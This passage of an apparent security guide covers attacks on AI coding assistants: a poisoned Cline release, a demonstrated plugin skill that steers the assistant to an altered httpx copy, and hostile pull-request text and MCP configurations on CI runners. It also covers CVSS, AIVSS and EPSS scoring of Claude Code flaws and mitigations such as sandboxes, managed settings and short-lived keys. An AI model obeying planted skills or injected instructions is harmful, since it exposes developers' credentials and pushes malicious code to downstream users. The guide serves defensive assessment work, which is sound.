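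Likhith and Plate disagree about the harm. Likhith describes OpenClaw as a lasting foothold for an attacker because it includes a background service that can run commands and keeps running after a restart. Plate rates the impact as low because the altered package neither installed nor started that service. Plate's account fits the single added instruction better. Cline also found no malicious code in the package and no theft of user data. An assessor can record this as about 4,000 downloads of a package that installed an unwanted but mostly idle program.

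The outsider could just as easily have chosen a more harmful program, such as an installation script that collected credentials. That script would have had the same reach as the s1ngularity malware. Some victims would have been developers with tokens for publishing their own packages, and the attack could have spread further through those packages. An assessor should therefore judge a release workflow by how many people install what it publishes, as well as by the secrets on the runner.

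The security company StepSecurity, where Likhith works, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Earlier releases had come from Cline's release workflow, with a signed record that linked each package to its source code. Version 2.3.0 had no such record, because someone had published it directly with the token. Cline published an advisory the same day, but OSV's database entry for it, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), is dated two days later. A check for the signed record would therefore have protected users sooner than a scanner that relies on that database.

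Plate concludes from the package's data that Cline had set up signed publishing but left token publishing enabled. Cline has since moved to signed publishing only, which stops a stolen token from working. It wouldn't stop an outsider whose code runs inside the release workflow, because the package would then get a genuine record. Cline addressed that risk separately by removing the shared cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials.

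### Plugins that choose the dependencies

An outsider can also change what a team builds without compromising a runner. Developers now often let an assistant install a project's dependencies. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes a Claude Code plugin from an unofficial marketplace with a skill for managing dependencies. When the developer asked for a common Python library, the skill directed the assistant to an altered copy from the attacker's source.

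The altered library, httpx in the demonstration, worked normally, so the project's tests would not have exposed it. Prompt Security, whose team did the research for SentinelOne, notes that the developer sees only routine messages about installing httpx and updating the project's list of packages. The plugin stays active in later sessions and can redirect other installations. If the unusual address ends up in the project's list of packages, the developer's colleagues and the CI runner will also install from it.

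SentinelOne demonstrated this attack with its own plugin and reported no victims. The attack also requires a developer to install the plugin first. But attackers do use marketplaces this way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention a coordinated campaign in February 2026 that targeted Claude Code and OpenClaw users and spread malware through more than 30 skills.

Approval prompts help little, because the developer has already asked for the library to be installed. Red Hat (2026) makes a similar point about plugins in general. The user agrees only to install the plugin, but a skill in it can then call a command that calls a script that contacts an MCP server.

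The assessor can test a plugin on a disposable machine by asking the assistant to add the same common library twice, first with the plugin on and then with it off. Both runs should download the same file from the same address. A reviewer can also check the project for package addresses outside the official registries. Many package managers can record a hash of each file and reject a file that doesn't match. This protects packages the team has already recorded, but a new package's first hash comes from whatever the assistant installed.

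### Assessing a workflow

The assessor starts with the workflow files, because one runner may carry out several workflows with different risks. Each workflow gets four answers.

1. Who can start it? The assessor lists the events and any setting that admits outsiders, then tries to start the workflow from an account with no rights in the repository. The GitHub App flaw showed that a documented limit can have gaps.
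2. Whose text does it read? Titles, descriptions, comments and changed files all count, and so do the project configuration and AGENTS.md. Cached files and folders that an earlier job left behind also belong here.
3. Which secrets does it hold? This means every secret that any process on the machine can read, even if the workflow hides it from the assistant.
4. What can it publish? The answer includes comments, code, packages and websites. The assessor should check what each token permits at the provider, since the word "nightly" in its name limits nothing.

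Meged recommends looking for places where one component labels something as safe and a more powerful one relies on that label. In practice, the assessor checks whether any workflow reads something that another can publish. In Cline's case, this check would have exposed the shared cache only if somebody had counted the cache as something the sorting workflow could publish, so it is worth counting every shared store that way.

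The booking team's runner has three workflows. Suppose every pull request triggers the assistant's review, and the team has given all three workflows the same secrets.

| Workflow | Who can start it | Whose text it reads | Which secrets it holds | What it can publish |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Tests | Anyone who opens a pull request | The stranger's code, tests and build scripts | AWS key, model API key, GitHub token | Cached files; with the keys, code and the live website |
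| Assistant's review | Anyone who opens a pull request | The same, plus the title, description, comments and MCP file | The same three | Review comments; with the keys, code and the live website |
| Release | A team member who accepts a change | Accepted code and cached files | The same three | The live website |

The tests are the most urgent problem. They run a stranger's code in the same environment as a key that can publish the website. Removing the assistant wouldn't fix this, because the tests don't involve it.

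Moving the AWS key to the release workflow would keep a stranger's pull request from publishing the website directly, but the assessor also has to check the indirect routes. The release workflow still loads cached files that the tests can change, as Cline's did. If the same machine runs all three workflows without being wiped in between, the stranger's code could also stay there until the release runs.

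The GitHub token expires when the job ends, but a change made with it stays in the repository. If the token permits changes to code, an outsider could use it to add a hook to the project's settings. The team's developers have trusted this folder for months, so Claude Code would run the hook the next time one of them updated the project and started a session. The AWS keys on the five laptops can open the customer database, although the runner's key can't. An outsider could therefore get from a pull request to the customer data in two steps, neither of which appears in the runner's row of the inventory.

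Microsoft suggests applying the "Agents Rule of Two" to the review workflow, under which a workflow should never combine untrusted text, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The team's review workflow combines all three. Removing the AWS key and limiting the GitHub token to comments would greatly reduce the potential damage, but the workflow would still break the rule because the assistant needs a model API key to run and has to post its review somewhere.

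The team could have a member read each stranger's change before starting the review, which makes the text somewhat more trustworthy but takes the member's time. Or the assistant could write the review without being able to post it, and a second job without a model could post the result as plain text. The second job would need a fresh copy of the project, since OpenAI's workflow failed because its two sessions shared a folder.

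Whichever design the team picks, the assessor can test it on a copy of the repository with dummy secrets. To test whether code runs without the model's involvement, the assessor can open a pull request from an outside account that adds an MCP server which creates an empty file when it starts. The pull request's description can also ask the assistant to post a particular word, which tests whether the model follows instructions from a stranger. Finally, the assessor can have the test code leave a marked file in the cache and check whether the release workflow loads it.

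## Scoring severity

Google's advisory gives the Gemini CLI flaw on CI runners a score of 10.0, while INCIBE also lists a score of 7.8 for it. Both scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Many teams fix flaws in the order of these scores, so assessors need to know why scores for the same flaw can differ.

FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports security incident response teams, maintains CVSS. Version 3.1 dates from 2019 and version 4.0 from 2023, and a CVE record may contain a score from each. In both versions, a score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and anything lower is low.

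### Working out a CVSS 3.1 score

The scorer answers eight questions about the flaw, and all but one of the answers have fixed numbers. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists these numbers.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Possible answers |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attack comes from | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.2 |
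| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker can strike at will or needs preparation | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether a user has to do something | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed, which selects the formula |
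| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

A score should come with its vector, a string of abbreviations that records the answers. For an unchanged scope, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives this formula:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

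A hostile project might run code on a laptop with the developer's privileges. That code can read, change or delete anything the developer can, so the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high. The attacker needs no preparation and no account on the laptop. A scorer might call this a local attack that needs user action, because the developer has to open the project.

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.873

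Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835

Score = 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8

If the scorer changes only the attack vector or the user interaction, the impact stays at 5.873 but the score moves a long way.

| Attack vector | User action | Exploitability | Score | Rating |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Local | Required | 1.835 | 7.8 | High |
| Local | None | 2.515 | 8.4 | High |
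| Network | Required | 2.835 | 8.8 | High |
| Network | None | 3.887 | 9.8 | Critical |

The same damage on the same laptop can therefore score from 7.8 (high) to 9.8 (critical), depending on two of the scorer's answers. If a team repairs critical flaws this week and high ones next month, those two answers determine when it fixes the flaw.

Under version 3.1, the highest possible score with an unchanged scope is 9.8, so a 10.0 always means the scorer decided that the damage crosses a security boundary. The formula for a changed scope calculates impact differently, gives more weight to attacks that require some privileges, and multiplies the final sum by 1.08.

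Different answers can produce the same score. "Low privileges" and "user interaction required" both have the value 0.62, so a flaw also scores 7.8 if the attacker needs an ordinary account on the machine but no help from its user. INCIBE's score for Gemini CLI could describe either that case or one in which a victim opens a hostile folder. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, and an assessor should ask for it if it is missing.

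The constants in the formula look arbitrary, and the specification doesn't explain them. The changed-scope formula, for example, raises one term to the 15th power. Mell and colleagues therefore tested the scores against expert judgement. Twelve members of the group that maintains CVSS compared 66 vectors, which cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in NVD, and the researchers combined their judgements. The official scores differed from the closest set of scores that fitted those judgements by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 points at most.

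So the formula does roughly what its maintainers want, though the study didn't compare scores with the harm from real attacks. A difference of a tenth or two between flaws means very little. The two-point gap in the table is much too large to be explained by the formula, so an assessor who disagrees with it would have to challenge the answers.

### Local or network?

FIRST's guide initially seems to classify flaws triggered by hostile projects as local. It counts a flaw as local if the user has to download or receive malicious content, even if the attacker is on another continent. The guide's example is a program that opens a malicious document from a website. Version 3 had the same rule, and Flashpoint, a security company, called it one of the bigger concerns with that version, because a flaw in a PDF reader counts as local even though the attacker isn't a local user.

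A hostile project resembles that document because Git downloads it to disk and a separate program, the coding assistant, then reads the files. On this reading, the attack is local and scores 7.8.

But the guide makes an exception if the vulnerable program itself receives the malicious data, as a browser does. An assistant that fetches a web page or a bug report during a session fits this description well. If the developer asks the assistant to clone the project, the scorer could argue that the assistant received the malicious data, although Git downloaded it.

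A second exception covers attacks that need a network connection to succeed. The guide describes a local program that an attacker tricks into sending sensitive data to a server, and classes this as a network attack. CVE-2026-21852 is almost the same case, since a project's settings made Claude Code send the developer's API key to an outsider. "Network" is therefore right for the key leak, but harder to defend for CVE-2025-59536, in which a project's MCP servers started before the user had consented. Scorers chose "network" for both. Under version 3.1, choosing "local" for the MCP flaw would lower its score from 8.8 to 7.8.

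NIST's scorers were less consistent about user interaction. They decided that the MCP flaw required user action and the key leak did not, although in both cases the victim starts Claude Code in a hostile project. If the key leak were scored as requiring user action, its score would drop from 7.5 to 6.5 and its severity from high to medium.

Disagreements like this are common. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 10/18/2025* (2025) compares GitHub's ratings with NIST's, metric by metric, and reports 78.1% agreement. In one example, GitHub rated the integrity impact as low and NIST rated it as none.

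CVSS 4.0 classes user action as "passive" if the user does something ordinary and doesn't override a protection, and "active" if the user takes a specific, conscious step or dismisses a safeguard. This could distinguish the MCP flaw from the earlier hooks flaw, which has the same score from GitLab but needed the user to accept the trust dialog. But scorers would then face the same dispute over consent, because they would have to decide whether clicking "Yes, proceed" is a conscious step or a reflex.

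### What version 4.0 adds for stolen keys

The scope metric in CVSS 3.1 has only two values, so it can't record how badly an attack damages a second system. Version 4.0 replaces it with two sets of impact metrics. The first set (VC, VI and VA) measures the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system. The second set (SC, SI and SA) measures the same losses in subsequent systems, which are other systems that the attack harms through the first. If a flaw on a developer's laptop leaks a key to the team's cloud workspace, the laptop is the vulnerable system and the workspace can be a subsequent one.

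Version 4.0 scores come from expert comparisons rather than a short formula. The maintainers sorted 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups and repeatedly asked experts which of two groups was more severe. They used the Elo method, which also ranks chess players, to turn the answers into a ranking, then fitted the ranking to the scale from 0 to 10. Five members of a group of more than 30 chose the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the maintainers averaged their choices. Online calculators look up the score for a given vector.

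Losses on subsequent systems raise a flaw's severity score. GitHub scored the MCP flaw 8.7, counting full losses on the laptop and none on subsequent systems. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, gives an example that scores 9.4 with full losses on both the vulnerable system and subsequent systems. That example scores higher even though it requires active user interaction, which by itself lowers severity. If GitHub had also counted full losses on subsequent systems, the MCP flaw would have scored at least 9.4 and been rated critical.

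The next table gives the official scores for three Claude Code flaws and the metric values behind them. GCVE (2025) and GCVE (2026) reproduce the full records for the first two, and the third comes from OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026). All five vectors describe a network attack with low complexity and no privileges required, so the table includes only the values that differ. None of the vectors records a loss on other systems. The scope is unchanged under version 3.1, and SC, SI and SA are all "none" under version 4.0. Version 4.0 also has a metric for attack requirements, which are conditions that must already hold on the vulnerable system, and GitHub recorded none.

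| Flaw | Score | Version and scorer | User action | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| CVE-2025-59536: MCP servers start before consent | 8.7 | 4.0, GitHub | Passive | High | High | High |
| The same | 8.8 | 3.1, NIST | Required | High | High | High |
| CVE-2026-21852: API key goes to the wrong address | 5.3 | 4.0, GitHub | Passive | Low | Low | Low |
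| The same | 7.5 | 3.1, NIST | None | High | None | None |
| CVE-2026-24052: Claude Code contacts attackers' sites without asking | 7.1 | 4.0, GitHub's advisory database | Passive | High | None | None |

The MCP flaw's scores of 8.7 and 8.8 are both correct, and the difference isn't meaningful because they come from different versions of the scoring system. The key leak's scores reflect a real disagreement about impact. GitHub's 5.3 assumes a low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, while NIST's 7.5 assumes a high loss of confidentiality only.

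An assessor will also come across scores given without their vectors, such as 7.0 for CVE-2026-72718 in goose, 9.8 for CVE-2026-50548 in Cursor and 10.0 for CVE-2026-12537 in Gemini CLI. These scores aren't enough to rank the flaws until someone has compared the vectors. For example, if the Cursor score uses CVSS version 3.1, only one vector produces it: a network attack with low complexity, no privileges required, no user interaction, unchanged scope and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the assessor finds that a developer has to do something first, the score drops to 8.8.

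For Gemini CLI, "no user action" is reasonable on a CI runner, where a stranger can start the assistant. On a laptop, a developer would have to open the hostile folder, which better fits the 7.8 score. FIRST allows separate scores for different platforms if the publisher explains which score applies to which platform, and requires the highest score if the publisher gives only one.

### Does 5.3 reflect the harm to shared files?

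An attacker who stole a developer's API key through CVE-2026-21852 could also have reached the team's shared files, if the key's workspace held any. GitHub's CVSS vector lists only low impacts on the vulnerable system and none on other systems.

One argument for a lower score is that FIRST tells scorers to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. In one of its examples, a web server reveals the administrator's password, but the scorer doesn't know whether the attacker has anywhere to use it. The scorer should then count only a serious loss of confidentiality. (The vector printed beside this example records a loss of availability instead, which is presumably a mistake.) Some stolen Claude Code keys would also not have given an attacker access to any shared files.

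Even by this cautious rule, 5.3 seems too low. A complete API key is as sensitive as a password, so the loss of confidentiality should be rated high. That change gives the same vector as CVE-2026-24052, which scores 7.1.

The reason for caution is also weaker here. In FIRST's next example, a password leaks to someone who can already log in to the machine, and the scorer counts high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability because the attacker can clearly use the password. A thief can likewise use an API key over the internet from almost anywhere.

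GitHub's vector doesn't record the loss of the workspace files, which should count as harm to either the vulnerable system or a subsequent one. The workspace may be part of the same system as Claude Code, because they share a key. FIRST says that a flaw in a web application which exposes its database usually harms only one system, because the application and database share credentials and belong to the same security scope. If the same reasoning applies to Claude Code and the workspace, the harm to the files counts as harm to the vulnerable system, and those losses should be rated high.

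Scorers also need to classify the type of loss carefully. FIRST counts deleting files as a loss of integrity, not availability, as long as the service itself keeps running. It does not count filling up shared storage as harm to a subsequent system, because the attacker uses the application's normal abilities and breaches no boundary. CVSS has no metric for financial loss, so a thief who runs up a bill of $80,000 changes the score only if the victim also loses data or service.

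The score of 5.3 is therefore a poor guide for the booking team. The team can correct it with the environmental metrics, which let the user of a product replace the published answers with ones that fit its own systems. If the team keeps the only copies of important files in the workspace, it would record a high loss of confidentiality and integrity there. FIRST labels a published base score CVSS-B and a score adjusted this way CVSS-BE.

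### When the vendor says there is nothing to score

A flaw usually gets an official severity score only after somebody accepts that it is a flaw. The security company Cato reported a set of findings in Cursor under the name DuneSlide, and Cursor first rejected them as out of scope. Cursor later fixed them, and the results include CVE-2026-50548, which is scored 9.8. An assessor looking for official scores before then would have found none for these flaws, although the software was just as vulnerable.

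Cato and Wiz both cite a second number, CVE-2026-50549. Wiz uses it for Cursor's part of GhostApproval, so DuneSlide seems to involve at least one weakness of the same kind, in which a link in the project redirects a write to a file outside the project. An assessor who treats DuneSlide and GhostApproval as entirely separate would count this weakness twice.

An assessor can use the same questions to score behaviour that has no CVE, such as TrustFall, as long as the score is attributed to the assessor and not the vendor.

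### OWASP's score for agents

CVSS has no metric for what an AI agent might do with a flaw. Its scores can also fail to distinguish flaws that depend on prompt injection from those that don't. NVD lists a Claude Code flaw, fixed in version 1.0.105, that an attacker can exploit reliably only by getting untrusted text into the model's context. That flaw has the same vector and score (8.7) as the MCP flaw, which didn't depend on the model.

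OWASP's AIVSS tries to fill this gap by adding an uplift to the CVSS score. It uses only version 4.0 scores. Version 0.8 of AIVSS has these equations:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1.00 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

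AIVSS is harder to apply to CVE-2026-21852 than it looks from the equations, because the document can be read in two ways. Its scoring table rates what the agent can do, but some of its worked examples rate the part an ability plays in the attack. In the example of a compromised software library, the natural-language factor gets 0 because "natural language plays no role". The next table shows the key leak scored both ways, for Claude Code in Auto mode on one of the booking team's laptops. The values are judgements, and another assessor might change several by half a point.

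| Factor | What the assistant can do | Part it plays in the key leak |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Acts without human approval | 1 | 1 |
| Has powerful tools | 1 | 0 |
| Takes instructions in natural language | 1 | 0 |
| Uses its surroundings to decide | 1 | 0 |
| Behaves unpredictably | 0.5 | 0 |
| Is hard to audit | 0.5 | 0 |
| Keeps memory | 0.5 | 0 |
| Changes identity or permissions | 0.5 | 0 |
| Works with other agents | 0 | 0 |
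| Can change itself or write and run code | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 7 | 1 |

The first reading gives an uplift of 4.7 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 3.19 and an AIVSS score of 8.5. The second gives an uplift of 4.7 × 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.46 and a score of 5.8. Both calculations assume weak mitigation, the default.

The second reading makes more sense for this flaw. The key left the laptop before the model had done anything, so an assistant with no tools or memory would have leaked it too. The 8.5 score is closer to the harm a thief could do in the workspace, but only by coincidence, because it is based on the assistant's abilities rather than on what the key gives access to.

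Several other objections apply to AIVSS more generally.

- It pushes most scores to the top. In the first eight of OWASP's worked examples, the CVSS scores run from 5.8 to 9.4 and three are critical. After the uplift, seven of the eight are critical and the other is 8.9. A team that wants to know what to repair first has less to go on than before.
- Unpredictability only ever raises the score. An agent that behaves erratically is harder to control, but a hostile instruction that works half the time is also less useful to an attacker than one that always works.
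- OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor, yet the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum. With strong mitigation, the second reading above gives 3.9, well below the 5.3 it started from.
- The precision is false. OWASP itself warns against ranking flaws by decimals within one severity band or averaging their scores, and describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that still needs testing against real deployments.

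OWASP recommends restricting the agent rather than concentrating on the patch when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score. That is good advice for prompt injection, where the agent's reach determines the damage, but it would be bad advice for a flaw at startup, which an update fixes however much freedom the assistant has.

The ten factors are still a decent checklist for identifying what an assistant can do, but the final score adds little to a CVSS vector and an inventory of credentials. An assessor who has to report the score should include the ten factor values and the version of the scoring method, because OWASP expects the method to change.

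### How likely is an attack?

NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". A base score reflects how much harm an attack could do and how hard it is to carry out, but not whether anyone is attempting it.

Severity scoring matters more as the number of known flaws grows. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,492 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database for 2026 up to 23 September, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each year from 2023 to 2025.

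Three public sources help show which flaws attackers use or are likely to use. The US agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and a flaw on it deserves immediate attention. CISA also adds a short note to many CVE records, including whether it knows of any exploitation. FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will use a flaw in the next 30 days.

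| | CVE-2025-59536 (MCP servers) | CVE-2026-21852 (API key) |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| EPSS probability | 24.9% on 29 October 2026 | 0.034% on 13 May 2026 |
| EPSS rank | Above about 98% of scored flaws | Above about 10% of scored flaws |
| CISA's note on exploitation | None, 3 October 2025 | None, 21 January 2026 |
| Can an attacker automate the attack, in CISA's view? | No | Yes |

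By these estimates, the MCP flaw is about 700 times as likely to be exploited, a difference that can't be inferred from the two CVSS scores. The ratio is rough because the estimates are dated more than five months apart and EPSS values change over time.

CISA's notes are evidence only that the agency knew of no attacks on the day each CVE record was published. It wrote the first note about seven hours after its CVE record came out and the second within an hour of its own, when there had been almost no time to observe an attack. Neither note had changed by the time GCVE captured the records. An assessor who quotes either note should include its date. CISA's answers about automation are also hard to reconcile, because an attacker would spread attacks on either flaw in the same way, by getting developers to open a hostile project.

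A low EPSS value isn't proof of safety either. EPSS is trained on observed exploitation, and exploitation of flaws in coding assistants is hard to detect. A request that sends a stolen key to an attacker's server looks much like any other encrypted web request, and the victim may not notice the theft until they are billed for the key's use.

These records don't cover attacks that work without a flaw in the assistant, such as the s1ngularity malware and malicious skills. An assessor who judged likelihood only by CVE numbers would miss some of the attacks with the most confirmed victims.

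CVSS version 4.0 accounts for this evidence in its threat metric, which records whether attackers are using the flaw, whether a demonstration is public, or whether neither is known. If the scorer leaves the metric blank, as GitHub did for both flaws, the score is calculated as if attackers were using the flaw, so filling it in can lower the score but not raise it.

### Who reports the flaws

Many of the disclosures about coding assistants come from companies that sell security products, including Check Point, Wiz, Adversa AI, AIR Security, Forever Security and Cato. A flaw with a memorable name and a CVSS score of 9.8 is good advertising for them, so they have a reason to test the most damaging set-up, to choose the more severe answer when CVSS allows two, and to describe every user of a product as exposed.

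The findings can be true despite the commercial interest behind them. Vendors confirmed and fixed many of them, and anyone can repeat the calculator test. The commercial interest has more effect on the claims around a finding, such as how many people it affects and how easily an attack could start. It also influences what gets studied, since a company that sells plugin security will look for flaws in plugins. Even a convincing demonstration by researchers doesn't show that an attack has taken place.

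The makers of the assistants, by contrast, gain from a low score, or from a decision that the behaviour is intended and needs no score. The record for CVE-2026-21852 links to Anthropic's own advisory, and NIST, which sells neither assistants nor protection for them, rated the flaw higher. For an important finding, an assessor should answer the CVSS questions before looking at the published vector, then explain any difference.

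### Ranking a team's own findings

Suppose the booking team's assessor has three findings. The CI runner still executes strangers' tests in the same environment as the AWS key. One laptop has an old version of Claude Code, 2.0.60. The team also received an alert about CVE-2025-59536 because a scanner found the name "Claude Code" on the other four laptops, which run current versions.

| Finding | Official score | Likelihood | Does the team have the flaw? | Order |
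| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Strangers' tests run beside the AWS key | None | Anyone with a GitHub account can try it today | Yes | 1 |
| CVE-2026-21852 on the old laptop | 5.3 | EPSS of 0.034% in May | Yes, because the fix came in 2.0.65 | 2 |
| CVE-2025-59536 on the other laptops | 8.7 | EPSS of 24.9% in October | No, because the fix came in 1.0.111 | No repair needed |

Sorting the findings by official score would put them in reverse order of severity. The only finding with a high score doesn't affect the team, and the worst problem has no official score because it is a mistake in the team's own set-up. The assessor can still score that mistake with CVSS 3.1. It scores 10.0 because a stranger can exploit it over the network at will, without privileges or anyone's help, and the damage spreads from the runner to the live website.

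The old laptop comes second, but updating it takes a few minutes, so in practice the team might as well do that first.

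## Limiting exposure and responding to a compromise

Moving the AWS key where strangers' tests can't reach it would close the booking team's worst security gap, but an outsider might find another. The team needs several measures, so that if one fails, the others still limit the damage. The table lists seven, ordered by how much each can still limit the damage if all those above it have failed. The team doesn't have to set them up in this order. It could add a spending cap early, since that takes only a few minutes.

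| Measure | Risk types it limits | Cost in convenience |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without credentials | Remote code execution, consent bypass, credential exposure, workflow manipulation | Setting up the environment and copying projects in and out |
| Use short-lived keys with a narrow scope | Credential exposure, workflow manipulation, resource misuse | More frequent sign-ins, and jobs that stop when a key expires |
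| Set a central policy that projects cannot override | Remote code execution, consent bypass | An administrator has to approve new hooks and MCP servers |
| Restrict outgoing network traffic | Credential exposure | Questions about new addresses, and some tools that don't work |
| Keep CI secrets away from assistants that read strangers' text | Workflow manipulation, credential exposure | Extra jobs and a separate release step |
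| Set spending caps | Resource misuse | Work stops when the team reaches the cap |
| Keep backups that the developer's key cannot delete | Data loss from any type except resource misuse | A second account, storage fees and practice at restoring |

Vendors explain these measures in detail but give almost no figures on how many attacks they stop. Most of the evidence comes from incidents.

### Disposable environments

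Claude Code's built-in sandbox is not enough for a stranger's project, because hooks and MCP servers run outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes several ways to isolate the whole program. The sandbox runtime, still a research preview, isolates it on the developer's own machine with little setup. A container takes more work to set up, and a virtual machine takes the most but isolates the project best because it has its own operating system. Anthropic also offers cloud sessions on virtual machines it runs itself, which need almost no setup and keep the user's GitHub token outside the machine.

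If the sandbox shares a folder with the developer's laptop, a hostile program can change files that the developer later opens outside the sandbox. If the program can also write to Claude Code's settings, it can add a hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code is used. Instead of sharing a folder, the developer should copy the project into the sandbox, copy out only files that somebody has read, and delete the rest.

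The environment needs at least one credential because the assistant needs access to a model. The booking team could create a key that expires after three hours and works only in an empty workspace with a small spending cap. Hostile code could still steal the key and anything in the project, but it couldn't reach the customer database.

There is little measured evidence for this protection. Neither AIShellJack nor the skill study compared assistants with and without isolation.

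### Keys that expire

If hostile code runs on an ordinary laptop, the damage depends mostly on the keys it finds. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists the lifetime options for a new key as 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days, a custom period or no expiry. An organisation can set a maximum, which also removes the option of no expiry. Nobody can extend a key's lifetime later. Anthropic sends no warning before a key with a lifetime of less than a week expires, so an automated job that uses one may stop unexpectedly.

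A program can also avoid storing a model API key. With workload identity federation, it proves its identity with a token from a service the team already trusts, such as GitHub Actions, and receives a short-lived access token. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced the feature's general availability on 17 June 2026, including for Claude Code. OpenAI has an equivalent for its API and Codex. Teams that use Claude through AWS can generate keys that last 12 hours by default, according to AWS.

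These methods help little if the laptop also stores a login that can issue new keys, or if a key's scope is too wide. The s1ngularity attack is the best evidence for short lifetimes, because many hours passed between most of the thefts and the attackers' use of the tokens.

### A policy that projects cannot override

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes settings that an organisation installs on every developer's machine and that override a project's own. Three are locks that make Claude Code accept only the organisation's hooks, MCP servers and permission rules, respectively. With the MCP lock on, Claude Code ignores any servers that a project adds to the list of allowed ones, which solves the problem with Adversa AI's advice to set an empty list of approved servers.

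A project might still change environment variables, which these three locks don't cover. Tests and build scripts still run as before. The settings apply only to Claude Code, so a team that also uses Codex needs a second policy, which it can write using PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* or OpenAI's instructions. A developer with administrator rights on the laptop can edit the policy, and so could malware that obtained those rights.

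If an organisation delivers one policy through Anthropic's console and another in a file on each laptop, Claude Code by default uses the console's policy and ignores most of the file without warning. The assessor can see which policy is in force by running Claude Code's status command. Policies on the device are harder for users to alter, but Anthropic notes that they don't apply to cloud sessions on its own servers.

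### Outgoing traffic

A network limit can stop code that has already read a key from sending it to an outsider. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each requested address against a list. The proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so hostile code may be able to name an approved site and reach another.

Attackers can also send stolen data to approved sites. The s1ngularity malware posted stolen secrets to GitHub, which most developers have to allow. Restricting network access to approved sites would have stopped a less careful attacker who used an unknown server, but probably not this attack.

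Two defaults weaken Claude Code's sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request permission to run it outside. An organisation can turn off both defaults, but some tools, including Docker, don't work in the sandbox and need an exception. Anthropic reports that sandboxing greatly reduces the number of approval prompts, which is more convenient for users but doesn't show that it prevents attacks.

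### CI secrets, caps and backups

If an assistant on a CI runner reads strangers' text, its job should have no secret that could be used to publish anything. Red Hat recommends read-only workflow permissions by default and short-lived publishing tokens that work for only one repository and one workflow. It also advises starting a release only when a maintainer adds a version tag, never when somebody merges a change. This would add a step to each of the booking team's releases, but a stranger's change could no longer go live just because a tired developer accepted it. The assistant would still need access to a model, and jobs could still affect one another through shared caches.

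A spending cap limits how much a thief can spend with a stolen key, however they got it, but it doesn't protect files or code. Anthropic lets administrators set a monthly cap and alerts for each workspace. Only the Claude Code workspace supports monthly caps for individual users, which would keep one stolen key from using up everyone's budget. Claude Enterprise customers can also set a limit for each member through Anthropic's *Spend Limits API*.

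Backups come last because they matter only after a deletion has succeeded. They can't recover stolen data or undo a fraudulent refund. The PocketOS deletion is a good reason to keep backups in a separate account. The team should also practise restoring the website, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

### Why updating is not enough

Most flaws in this field are fixed in a later version, and a team that doesn't update remains exposed to attacks that anyone can read about. But the team can't rely on alerts to learn when an update is urgent.

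Until September 2026, a malicious MCP server could run code on a developer's machine when the developer signed in to it through OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant from Anomaly. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), the server supplied the web address of the sign-in page, and OpenCode passed it to a helper program that opened it in a browser. On Windows and its built-in Linux system, the helper put the address in a shell command without making it safe first, so part of the address could run as a command. Checking that the address began with "https" would not have stopped the attack, which used an ordinary https address.

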